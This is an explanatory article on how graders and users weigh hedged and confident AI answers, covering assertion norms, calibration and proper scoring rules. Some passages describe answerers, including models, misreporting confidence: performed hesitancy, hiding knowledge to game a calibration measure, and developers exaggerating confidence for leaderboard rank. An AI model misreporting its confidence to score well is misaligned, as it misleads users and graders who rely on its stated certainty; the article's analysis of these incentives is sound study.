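# Hedged and Confident AI Answers: How Graders and Users Should Weigh Expressed Uncertainty

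## What it means to hedge an answer

A hedge is wording that makes an answer less committal without changing what it states. Common hedges include "I think", "probably" and "if I'm not mistaken". Linguists and philosophers have written about hedges since the 1970s, mostly with human speakers in mind. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now hedge too. Users have to decide how far to rely on a hedged answer, and human or automated graders have to score it. Developers use those scores to compare and train models.

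An AI asked when the Seven Years' War began could answer "It began in 1756," "I think it began in 1756," or "I am certain it began in 1756." All three answers give the correct year. The first is a plain answer because it has no qualification. In the third, "I am certain" is a strengthener, wording that makes an answer more committed.

Researchers use the word "hedge" in different ways. The linguist George Lakoff applied it to words that make the content of a sentence fuzzier. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt for extracting hedges from models' answers that lists both "sounds familiar" and "I know for a fact" as hedges. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) keep the word for expressions that weaken the speaker's commitment, and this narrower sense is the useful one for grading.

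### What a plain answer commits a speaker to

Assertion is the act of stating something as a fact, and many philosophers think a rule governs it. The best-known candidate is the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1996 and 2000. Under this norm, one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lays out the evidence, most of which comes from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair response to "It began in 1756", even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. "It began in 1756, but I don't know that it did" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Many people also find it wrong to say flatly, before a lottery draw, that a particular ticket will lose, even when the odds against it are enormous. Defenders of the norm say this is because nobody knows yet that the ticket will lose. If they are right,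 a very high probability is not enough to justify a flat statement.

Adding "I think" to the absurd sentence "It began in 1756, but I don't know" makes it ordinary. Benton and van Elswyk take this pattern as a sign that knowledge is the standard a speaker hedges against. They divide hedges into attitudinal ones, which report a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect"), and evidential ones, which point to a source that people usually regard as unreliable ("reportedly", "perhaps"). Anyone who states something presents themselves as having some position towards it, such as knowing, believing or guessing it, and the stronger that position, the more responsible they are for its truth. Both kinds of hedge reduce the speaker's responsibility by presenting a weaker position.

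A speaker who hedges is still responsible for being as unsure as the hedge implies. On this account, a person who says "I think it was 1756" misreports how much they know if they have no idea of the date, or if they are reading it from an encyclopedia.

A hedged answer can also be wrong. Benton and van Elswyk give the example of "Jane probably left the party". In reply to "Who left the party?", the speaker puts forward the claim that Jane left, and a listener who knows that only Jack left can answer "That's false". In reply to "Who probably left the party?", the speaker makes a claim about probability, so "probably" is part of the content rather than a hedge. A grader therefore has to read the answer together with the question. If the question was about a fact, a false answer is still false when it is hedged.

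Strengtheners, unlike hedges, increase a speaker's commitment to a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, the philosopher John Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by the credibility each requires. "I am certain it began in 1756" comes close to a guarantee, so its speaker bears more responsibility if the year is wrong.

The knowledge norm has many rivals. Some philosophers require only that an assertion be true, or that it be reasonable to believe, while others demand certainty. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) propose the weakest requirement, which is that people should say what they believe, and they hold that belief requires little confidence. They imagine Liam, who is 55% confident that a friend will bring Indian food to dinner and gives lower odds to Chinese, Thai and Italian. When someone asks what the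 friend will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is an unremarkable reply. They also imagine a game-show contestant who has to say when the Seven Years' War started. The contestant admits to not knowing but, when the host insists on a guess, says flatly that it started in 1760. The year is wrong, but Mandelkern and Dorst see nothing improper in the answer.

A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that the contestant is guessing, which is a different act from asserting and follows a different rule. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that they know of no way to distinguish guesses from assertions without already assuming the strong norm. The dispute is unresolved, but a model taking a test that gives no credit for blank answers is in the same position as the game show contestant, so an unhedged answer on such a test is poor evidence that the model was confident.

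A language model may not be able to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that others must be able to sanction it. They argue that models trained further for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. This matters for hedges because, as van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony*, their effects rest on social norms that bind speakers. In this account, a hedge changes which attitude the hearer may reasonably form and reduces the speaker's responsibility. If nobody can hold a chatbot to those norms, its users need some other reason to treat "I think" as a sign of doubt. The obvious one is the model's track record, meaning how often its answers are right with those words and how often they are right without them.

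### Why speakers hedge

The standard reason to hedge is low confidence. A student who half remembers a history lesson says "I think it was 1756" to show that they are unsure of the date. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that people who state something signal by default that they know it, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one.

Sometimes the uncertainty lies in the subject matter. A classicist who has read everything on the question may still say that one poet "probably" did not compose both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, because the evidence is unsettled. Psychologists have long separated uncertainty that comes from a person's own lack of knowledge, as with a die that has already landed under a cup, from uncertainty that comes from the world, as with a die still to be thrown. *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017)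 tested whether the grammatical subject marks the difference. Speakers chose "I" phrases more often for outcomes that someone could know, but also for higher probabilities, so the pronoun is only a rough guide to where the doubt comes from. The distinction matters to a grader because "I am not sure" about a settled date shows a gap in the answerer's knowledge, while "it is not certain" about a disputed date may be the most accurate answer available.

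People also hedge to be polite, and a polite hedge can mean nearly the opposite of doubt. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine a family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, or from deafness. The two conditions are about equally common there. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news gently. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. Those who interpreted "possibly" as tact gave deafness a best-fitting probability of 74% on average, compared with 55% among those who interpreted it as doubt. Among the 295 people who interpreted it as doubt in both cases, the probabilities for the two conditions were nearly equal. The experiment tested only one word in an imagined conversation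 and excluded people who thought insomnia was the worse news. Still, it shows that readers have to guess why someone is hedging before they can assign a probability to the hedge.

People also hedge to protect themselves. An adviser who says "it is possible that you will lose your investment" may be estimating a risk or softening bad news. Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012), in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers*, add that such wording can also make the adviser harder to blame if the prediction fails.

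A language model may hedge for none of these reasons. If its training rewarded cautious phrasing, it may open every answer with "To the best of my knowledge", even the answer to two plus two. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) calls such wording performed hesitancy, as opposed to genuine marking of uncertainty, and notes that earlier computational work on hedging did not separate the two. The two look the same on the page. Training could also teach a model to copy human tact or blame-avoidance, since its training text is full of both. Its hedges would then depend on the social setting of the question and have little to do with the chance of error.

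### Confidence and how to check it

"Confidence" can refer to three quantities, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about hedging. Internal confidence is how certain the model is by some measure of its processing. Stated confidence is the certainty its answer expresses in words or numbers. Perceived confidence is how certain a reader thinks the model is.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured internal, stated and perceived confidence. They measured internal confidence by the probability a model assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question, and by how often it returned the same answer over repeated runs. They measured stated confidence by the percentages and hedges that models wrote. To measure perceived confidence, they showed crowdworkers 560 answers in seven languages, with wording that ranged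 from very doubtful to very sure, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence each answer suggested. The typical range was about 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The comparison between languages is rough because each language had only seven to ten usable annotators. The width of the ranges is a more reliable finding, and it is evidence against any scheme that converts "probably" into one fixed number.

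The quality of a model's confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model that gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 errors. One that gives 95% to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones discriminates perfectly, because any cut-off between the two figures isolates every error, but it is badly overconfident about the answers it gets wrong.

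A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", which leaves the grader nothing to mark as true or false. Even a heavily hedged answer, such as "I could easily be wrong, but 1756", contains a claim that the grader can mark, in this case as correct.

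### Humility, timidity and vagueness

People often praise hedged answers as humble. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) define intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation involves believing that one has it, admitting it when appropriate, caring about it, and regretting it without hostility. Their opening example is Mary, a well-read teacher who admits when she doesn't know an author someone mentions, while others would nod knowingly. Humility in this sense is about accuracy as well as modesty. Someone whose memory is better than 95% of other people's has a limitation, since 5% do better, but if they think consistently, they will also own the strength of having a better memory than most people.

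Of the four parts of owning a limitation, only admission can show up directly in a model's answer. A grader does not need to settle whether anything in a language model corresponds to caring or regret. Whitcomb and colleagues also describe a student who cultivates humble habits purely to get good grades. They accept that the student is humble but say this humility is not an intellectual virtue, because it is not motivated by a desire for truth or understanding. A model that learned to admit its limits because graders rewarded it somewhat resembles that student. The motive matters little to a user who wants to know which answers to check, as long as the model admits its limits on the answers that need checking.

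Timidity is paying too much attention to one's limits or too little to one's strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues call it servility or diffidence, and give the example of a student who stays silent in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer. A model that gets nearly every date right but writes "I'm not sure" before each one is timid in this sense, and it misinforms readers just as an overconfident model would.

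Vagueness differs from hedging because it changes the content of the answer. "The war began in the middle of the eighteenth century" states less than "The war began in 1756", and a speaker can say it with complete confidence. If the war had begun in 1752, the vague answer would still be true, but "I think it began in 1756" would be false. Graders therefore lower the standard of detail when they give credit for vague answers, but not when they give credit for correct hedged ones.

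### How graders see an answer

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models. A model used this way, called an automated judge, receives a question, an answer and marking instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. It often also receives the correct answer, called a reference answer, to mark against. The judge either marks one answer on its own (single grading) or chooses the better of two (pairwise grading).

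The grading format affects how much a hedge can influence the result. A judge that only has to check whether an answer matches the key "1756" should pass all three replies about the Seven Years' War. A judge that has to choose between the plain reply and the hedged one can compare only their wording, because the content is identical. Unless the instructions allow a tie, it must reward one style over the other.

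Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then use its scores to train the chat model. If people have even a small but consistent preference for one manner of speaking, the chat model can learn to speak that way. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that reward models tend to favour high confidence.

### Three readings of "the same knowledge"

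Suppose two models both give 1756 as the year, one flatly and the other with "I think". The two answers may convey the same knowledge and deserve the same mark, but that depends on whether the difference in wording reflects a difference in the models' confidence.

The models may be equally confident and differ only in style. If both give 1756 an internal probability of 90%, perhaps one developer trained for brisk answers and the other for cautious ones. Marking the hedged answer down would then penalise a difference in style. But one wording may still fit the models' shared confidence better. If both gave 1756 a probability of 50%, the plain answer would overstate its model's confidence, and a grader who cares about honest reporting would have reason to prefer the hedged one.

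The models may instead agree on the year but differ in confidence, with the plain answer at 95% and the hedged one at 55%. Both answers are correct, so a test of correctness should score them alike. But the hedge is now informative, because a user about to print the date in a book has good reason to look it up after reading the hedged answer and less after the plain one. Graders testing for knowledge have some reason to prefer the more confident model, since philosophers closely tie knowledge to the right to assert something without hedging, but graders testing for honest reporting do not, since each model has described its own confidence fairly.

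A hedge may also be unrelated to whether the answer is right. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and puts "I think" in front of half its answers at random, about 40 of the 50 hedged answers will be right, and so will about 40 of the 50 plain ones. A reader who discards the hedged answers will lose many correct answers and avoid no more errors than by discarding answers at random. If instead 32 of the hedged answers and 48 of the plain ones were right, the hedges would help the reader decide which answers to check. A targeted hedge is one placed on an answer that is more likely to be wrong. An untargeted hedge deserves no weight in judging a single answer, though a grader looking at all 100 could fairly count the random hedging as a fault.

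A reader cannot tell from the two replies about 1756 which of these cases applies. To find out, someone has to measure the models' internal confidence, or collect many answers from each model and check how often the hedged and plain ones are right.

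## How scoring rules grade stated confidence

Weather forecasters had to check stated confidence against results long before anyone graded chatbots. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is in much the same position as a model that is 70% sure of a date. One day's weather can't prove the 70% right or wrong, but a long run of forecasts can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable. Meteorologists grade such runs with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

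Suppose four answerers take the same test of 100 factual questions and give identical answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. They differ only in the confidence they state:

- A says 100% every time.
- B says 70% every time.
- C says 90% on 60 answers, 54 of them right, and 40% on the other 40, 16 of them right.
- D uses the same two figures as often as C but scatters them at random, so that 42 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 are right.

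The percentages represent how confidently each answer is worded. A answers everything without hedging, while C's 40% represents a heavily hedged best guess that is more likely wrong than right. A grader who counts only right answers gives all four the same mark.

### Two scoring rules

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form, it is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. An answer at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while an answer at 40% scores 0.36 if right and 0.16 if wrong. C's total is therefore 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16 = 15, for an average of 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.21 for B, 0.27 for D and 0.30 for A.

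Brier's original formula, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, twice B's score, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

Under the logarithmic score, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the answerer gave to the actual outcome. An answer given at 90% confidence has a loss of 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong, because the answerer gave only a 10% chance to being wrong. The average loss is 0.46 for C, 0.61 for B and 0.78 for D. The order is the same as under the Brier score, but A's loss is now infinite because A gave zero probability to something that happened 30 times.

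### Why an honest report scores best

Brier worried about forecasters "hedging", meaning forecasting something other than what they believed in order to get a better score. (Saying "I think" is not hedging in this sense.) He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, and a few lines of algebra show that his score achieves this.

Suppose an answerer believes that an answer is right with probability p and reports q. With probability p the loss will be (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will be q². The expected loss is

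p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the report q. It is zero when q equals the belief p and positive otherwise, so reporting one's real belief is the single best policy. Someone who is 70% confident expects to lose 0.21 per answer by saying 70%, which is B's score, and 0.30 by saying 100%, which is A's.

This result depends on squaring the difference between report and outcome. If the penalty were the plain difference, the expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). Whenever p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so the best report is 100%, even if p is only slightly above one half. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) gives the example of two students who are 85% and 51% sure of an answer. Under a linear rule, both should claim certainty, and they get the same mark. For the four answerers,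 the linear penalty is 0.30 for both A (blanket certainty) and C (well-placed doubt), and 0.42 for both B (an honest 70%) and D (random hedging).

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report scores at least as well, on average, as any other, and strictly proper if the honest report scores better than every other. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Counting right answers is proper but not strictly proper, because someone who claims 100% confidence in every answer scores the same as someone who gives the same answers and reports their confidence honestly.

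There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they share a geometry that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971. Any bowl-shaped curve over the interval from 0 to 1 defines a rule, with rewards set by the tangent to the curve at the reported probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the reward if the answer is right, and its height at 0 is the reward if the answer is wrong. An answerer who believes the answer has probability p of being right therefore expects a reward equal to the tangent's height at p. The tangent touches the curve at only one point and lies below it everywhere else, so the expected reward is greatest when the answerer reports p. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), these rules became a standard way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

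### What the score is made of

A single average does not explain why B beats D or what C did to beat them both. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas along with a short derivation. The grader first puts together all the answers that carry the same stated confidence, and then works out:

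- calibration error: the squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers, averaged over all answers;
- resolution: the squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, averaged in the same way;
- base variance: the overall share of right answers times the overall share of wrong ones, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus base variance. (Meteorologists call the parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty.)

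| Answerer | Calibration error | Resolution | Base variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 100% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| B: always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C: 90% or 40%, well placed | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| D: 90% or 40%, at random | 0.06 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Base variance is the same for all four because they got the same answers right. A's score is higher than the base variance only because of overconfidence. A stated 100% confidence but was right 70% of the time, which adds 0.3 squared, or 0.09. B is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, like the earlier model that gave 70% to every answer. C is also perfectly calibrated, and it separates a group of answers that is 90% right from one that is 40% right. A user with time to check 40 answers would catch 24 of the 30 errors by checking C's hedged answers, but only 12 by checking D's, the same number expected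 from checking 40 answers at random.

D hedges exactly as often as C, but its score is only a little better than A's and is worse than B's, so D would have done better to say 70% throughout. Both C and D state confidence levels 20 points above and 30 points below their overall accuracy of 70%. C's accuracy changes to match its stated confidence, so these distances count as information and give C a resolution of 0.06. D's accuracy stays at 70% whatever confidence it states, so the same distances give D a calibration error of 0.06.

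Siegert's derivation shows that the calibration error is how much the score improves when a reader replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that level. This correction turns both A and D into B, because every group of their answers is 70% right. No correction can turn A, B or D into C. A reader who knows a model's record can repair its calibration, but can't get any information from hedges that fall at random.

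The three parts add up exactly only when the answers in a group share one stated figure. If an answerer uses many different figures, graders have to pool nearby ones into bins, which leaves a small remainder. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports remainders of 0.003 to 0.006 when it splits the Brier scores of two families of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These remainders are too small to affect its main comparison, between the models' stated confidence and a probe, a small program that estimates the chance of a right answer from a model's internal activity. The stated confidence had low resolution, and its calibration error was high because the models were overconfident. The probe had almost no calibration error and higher resolution, which shows that the models' internal activity contained better information about their errors than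 their stated confidence did.

### Why calibration is not enough by itself

Calibration error alone gives B and C the same perfect score of zero, but in practice B may well score better. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine someone whose true chances of being right vary evenly between one third and two thirds. If they report each chance exactly, almost no two reports are the same. The usual calibration measure then compares nearly every report with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and finds an error of at least a third per answer. If they say 50% every time, the measured error shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer. Hartline and colleagues prove that every previously known calibration measure has a version of this fault. Under each of them, whatever the results, an answerer who gives the average of their probabilities on every question looks at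 least as well calibrated as one who gives the probabilities themselves. They also construct a measure without the fault. It divides the answers into two groups by confidence level, squares the gap between total confidence and total right answers in each group, and averages over all possible dividing points.

That repair works when the answerer commits to every report before seeing any results. An answerer who learns each result before the next question has more ways to cheat. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) retells an example in which the first third of the outcomes are coin tosses and the rest are certain. An honest forecaster says 50% for every coin toss, but by bad luck perhaps 53% of them are positive. A dishonest forecaster notices this and keeps saying 50% for some later outcomes that are certain to be negative, until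 exactly half of the outcomes given 50% are positive. Hiding what they knew brings their measured calibration error to zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that no reasonable calibration measure can completely remove the incentive to do this in the sequential case, though some come extremely close.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that judging by calibration alone can favor a method that makes predictions worse. In an earlier study, researchers adjusted the confidence of seven image classifiers and chose the best adjustment method using only a measure of calibration error. Resin scored the same predictions with the Brier score and its parts. On a set of pictures in 100 categories, the chosen method had cut calibration error by more than nine tenths, but discrimination (Resin's term for resolution) fell by about four fifths, the share of pictures classified correctly dropped from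 78% to 48%, and the Brier score more than doubled. Brier had warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

### What one answer can show

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so graders should give credit for it to the set. Suppose a grader takes "I think it began in 1756" to mean 60% confidence, and the answer is right. With only one answer, the share of right answers can only be 0% or 100%, so any confidence between those will look miscalibrated, whatever the answerer's real chance of being right.

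The set of questions has to be fairly large. Bickel graded 1,030 students over five semesters on exams where they gave a probability to each of four options, which produced 61,800 probabilities to compare with the answer key. To judge whether a group of answers given the same probability was off, he computed the range in which 99% of results would fall if that probability were right. For 40 answers at 40%, his formula gives a range of about 20% to 60%, or between 8 and 24 right. D got 28 right in that group, so 100 questions are enough to show that D's 40% is wrong, but not to detect an answerer who says 40% and is right 50% of the time.

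A proper rule can score a single answer, but the result may look unfair. Suppose two answers give the same year, and the grader reads the plain one as 95% confident and the hedged one as 60%. If the year is right, the penalty is 0.0025 for the plain answer and 0.16 for the hedged one. If the year is wrong, the penalties are 0.90 and 0.36. The plain answer therefore scores better whenever the year is right, even if the evidence supported exactly 60% confidence and the plain answer was a bluff. A grader can detect the bluffing only over many answers, from the penalties on the wrong ones.

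A grader who takes marks off a hedged right answer is not necessarily doing anything wrong, since the Brier score does the same. The grader's treatment of wrong answers matters more. With the Brier losses above, moving from 60% to 95% lowers the loss by 0.16 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.54 when it is wrong, so confident wording improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 77.5%. If a grader instead gives 1 for a plain right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, and 0 for any wrong answer however worded, plain wording has the higher expected score at every level of belief. An answerer who wants marks should then never hedge, even on a wild guess.

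### When the confidence comes in words

Most answers express confidence in phrases rather than percentages, and the crowdworkers in the study by Terranova and colleagues read a range of probabilities into a typical phrase. If a grader turns "I think" into a number and then computes a Brier score, the score depends partly on which number the grader chose.

The damage is limited, however, because the choice of numbers affects only calibration error, one of Murphy's three parts. Resolution depends on how the answers are grouped and how often each group is right. Suppose C had written plain answers in place of 90% and "I think" in place of 40%, and a grader read these as 100% and 70%. C's calibration error would rise from zero to 0.042 and its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.19, still better than B's, while its resolution would stay at 0.06. A grader who distrusts every conversion table can instead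 compare how often the hedged and plain answers are right. For C the rates are 40% and 90%, and for D they are both 70%.

If one model means 40% by "I think" and another means 80%, a grader who assigns the phrase one number will misjudge at least one of them, and can discover this only by checking each model's record separately. Asking models for a percentage avoids this problem, but it tests something that users of ordinary chat rarely see.

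### When the grader cares only about content

A test that grades only correctness is compatible with scoring theory, and it gives all four answerers the same 70. But deducting a little for "I think" turns it into a test of confidence with an improper scoring rule.

Counting right answers also throws away information that a grader may want. Bickel points to two students choosing between two options, one 51% sure of the correct answer and the other 49% sure. They know almost the same amount, but on an ordinary exam one gets full marks and the other gets none. On one question in a class of 166, 81% of students favoured the correct option, but the class's average probability for it was only 69%. An instructor who saw only the first figure could have concluded that the class had mastered the topic.

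### How hard to punish extremes

Strictly proper rules all give the best expected score for stating one's true confidence, but they differ in how heavily they penalize being badly wrong. If A had said 99% instead of 100%, A's Brier score would have moved only from 0.30 to 0.29, while the logarithmic loss would have dropped from infinity to 1.39.

A user might rely on an answer only if its stated confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise discard it. A high threshold suits someone for whom an error would be seriously harmful. With a threshold of 80%, the matching losses are 0.8 for each wrong answer relied on and 0.2 for each right answer discarded. Over the 100 questions, this user loses 24 with A, 14 with B, 8 with C and 20 with D. A user with a threshold of 50% loses 15 with A or B, 11 with C and 23 with D. The loss with D is high because its random hedges lead this user to discard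 28 right answers. For this user, D is worse than A, although D has the better Brier score.

Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on 1989 work by Mark Schervish, explain that each proper scoring rule amounts to a different way of weighting users who act at different confidence thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, and so to people who will act only on near-certainty, which makes it better suited to testing answers about drug doses than answers to trivia questions.

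Bickel prefers the logarithmic score, even though it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to the correct option. His students knew from the first day that doing so meant failing or dropping the course, and they could choose in advance to have their zeros replaced by a small number such as 0.001. He also objects to the Brier score on tests where students give a probability to every option, because the score depends partly on how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong options. In five years of exam data, about 6% of students on a typical question would have received a lower Brier score than a classmate who gave the correct option less probability. This problem doesn't arise when the answerer gives one answer and one probability for it, as A to D do.

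The scoring rule used to train a language model can affect its forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to forecast news events, rewarding each with a different proper scoring rule. The Brier-trained copy best separated events that happened from events that did not, and the log-trained copy had the lowest calibration error. These differences were small, and training with most of the rules improved on the untrained model by a similar amount.

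### Easy questions and other ways to look good

Base variance depends on both the questions and the answerer. Someone who picks 100 easy questions, gets 95 right and says 95% every time has a Brier score of 0.0475, less than a third of C's. Their resolution is zero, so their confidence doesn't help a user tell which five answers are wrong. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of questions.

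Scores on the same test aren't fully comparable if answerers can skip questions. Leaving refusals out would favor the models that refuse most often on hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models on four-option questions, instead counts a refusal as a randomly chosen option at 25% confidence.

When the questions differ, graders can compute a skill score by dividing the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. If the reference is to always state the overall share of right answers, the person with the easy questions scores 0 and C scores 0.29. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores of this kind are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, though Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

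The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy also assumes that the answerer wants the highest expected score. A contestant who gains only by finishing first may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky. Bickel cites a 2007 analysis by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two competing forecasters should both push their figures towards 0% and 100%. Caution about losing marks has the opposite effect, encouraging answerers to spread probability more evenly. Bickel's own students were competing for grades and were still well calibrated over most of the range, which is some reassurance about people in a classroom, but developers who want the top place on a public ranking have a stronger reason to exaggerate.

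## What a hedge reveals about the answerer's competence

A scoring rule needs a record of many answers, but someone reading a single hedged answer usually has no such record. They may still judge the answerer's competence, reasoning that a person who knew the answer would not have needed to say "I think". This inference depends on people who know more being surer of their answers, and on people who are surer hedging less. If both are true, a hedge is evidence that the answerer knows less.

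The first premise holds fairly well among one person's answers. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a 1984 study by Stephenson in which the correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy averaged 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They doubted that this would carry over to eyewitnesses, who may feel they ought to know what happened because they were there. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose how precisely to answer, for example with a year, a decade or a century. If the students had always given their best guess on the finest scale, about 5% of the answers would have been right. When they chose the scale themselves, their finest-scale answers were right 56% of the time, so they mostly saved precision for things they knew.

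The premise is weaker when applied across different people. Experience can make people surer without making them more accurate, especially if they rarely find out whether they were right. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* gives the example of police officers, who become more confident that they can detect lies as they gain experience. Confidence can also come from ideological conviction. In *Are economists overconfident*, Kozlowski and Van Gunten analysed a survey of 51 economists at seven elite American universities and found that those whose views followed an ideological pattern were more certain than their colleagues, but only on topics close to the debate between free markets and government intervention.

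The second premise fails when people don't put their real confidence into words. Tact or fear of blame can lead people to hedge answers they are sure of, and people who bluff hide their doubts. Van Zant (2021) points out that advisers, unlike people who decide only for themselves, have social reasons to depart from their private judgments. People can also bluff without intending to deceive. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, because any answer they were sure of would have been too vague to be useful. When they could reply "don't know", they could avoid giving either kind of answer.

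### An example with experts and novices

Suppose half the people answering a set of questions are experts and half are novices, and a reader can't tell them apart. On easy questions, experts hedge 5% of the time and novices 40%. On hard questions, experts hedge 80% of the time because they know how little evidence there is, while novices hedge 50% of the time and bluff on the rest.

If 100 experts and 100 novices each answer an easy question, 5 experts and 40 novices will hedge. The chance that a hedged answer came from an expert is therefore 5 in 45, or 11%. On a hard question, 80 experts and 50 novices will hedge, and the chance rises to 80 in 130, or 62%.

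| Question | Experts who hedge | Novices who hedge | Chance of an expert after a hedge | Chance of an expert after a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 40% | 11% | 61% |
| Hard | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Unknown, half of each kind | 42.5% | 45% | 49% | 51% |

A reader who doesn't know how hard the question was learns almost nothing about the answerer's competence from the hedge. With these figures, a hedge suggests a novice if fewer than about 54% of the questions are hard, and an expert if more are.

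Two answers from the same person reveal much more about their competence than one. Suppose someone answers an easy question and a hard question and hedges on only one of them, and that hedging on one question doesn't affect their chance of hedging on the other. If they hedge on the hard question, the chance that they are an expert is 72%. If they hedge on the easy one, the chance is 5%. A reader who only counted hedges would rate them the same in both cases.

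A hedge can help readers judge whether an answer is right even where it is a poor guide to the answerer's competence. Suppose that on 100 hard questions, experts get 18 of their 20 plain answers right (90%) and 48 of their 80 hedged ones (60%), while novices get 8 of their 50 plain answers right (16%) and 4 of their 50 hedged ones (8%). Hedged answers are less reliable in both groups, so someone who knows the answerer should trust that person's hedged answers less than their plain ones.

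For a reader who doesn't know the answerer, the comparison reverses. Of all 130 hedged answers, 52 (40%) are right, compared with 26 of the 70 plain answers (37%). This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because most of the hedged answers come from experts and most of the plain ones from bluffing novices. A reader can therefore be justified in concluding from a hedge that an answer is less certain than the same person's other answers, even when the hedge doesn't justify concluding that the person knows less than others.

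### Why experts bluff too

Only novices bluffed in the example, but *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020) argues that even good experts dislike admitting ignorance if they care about their reputation. In the paper's model, an expert who wants to look competent advises a decision maker, and some questions are unanswerable. A competent expert always learns the answer to an answerable question, so if they find nothing, they know the question was unanswerable. An incompetent expert never learns the answer, so they can't tell whether the question was unanswerable or they lacked the ability to answer it.

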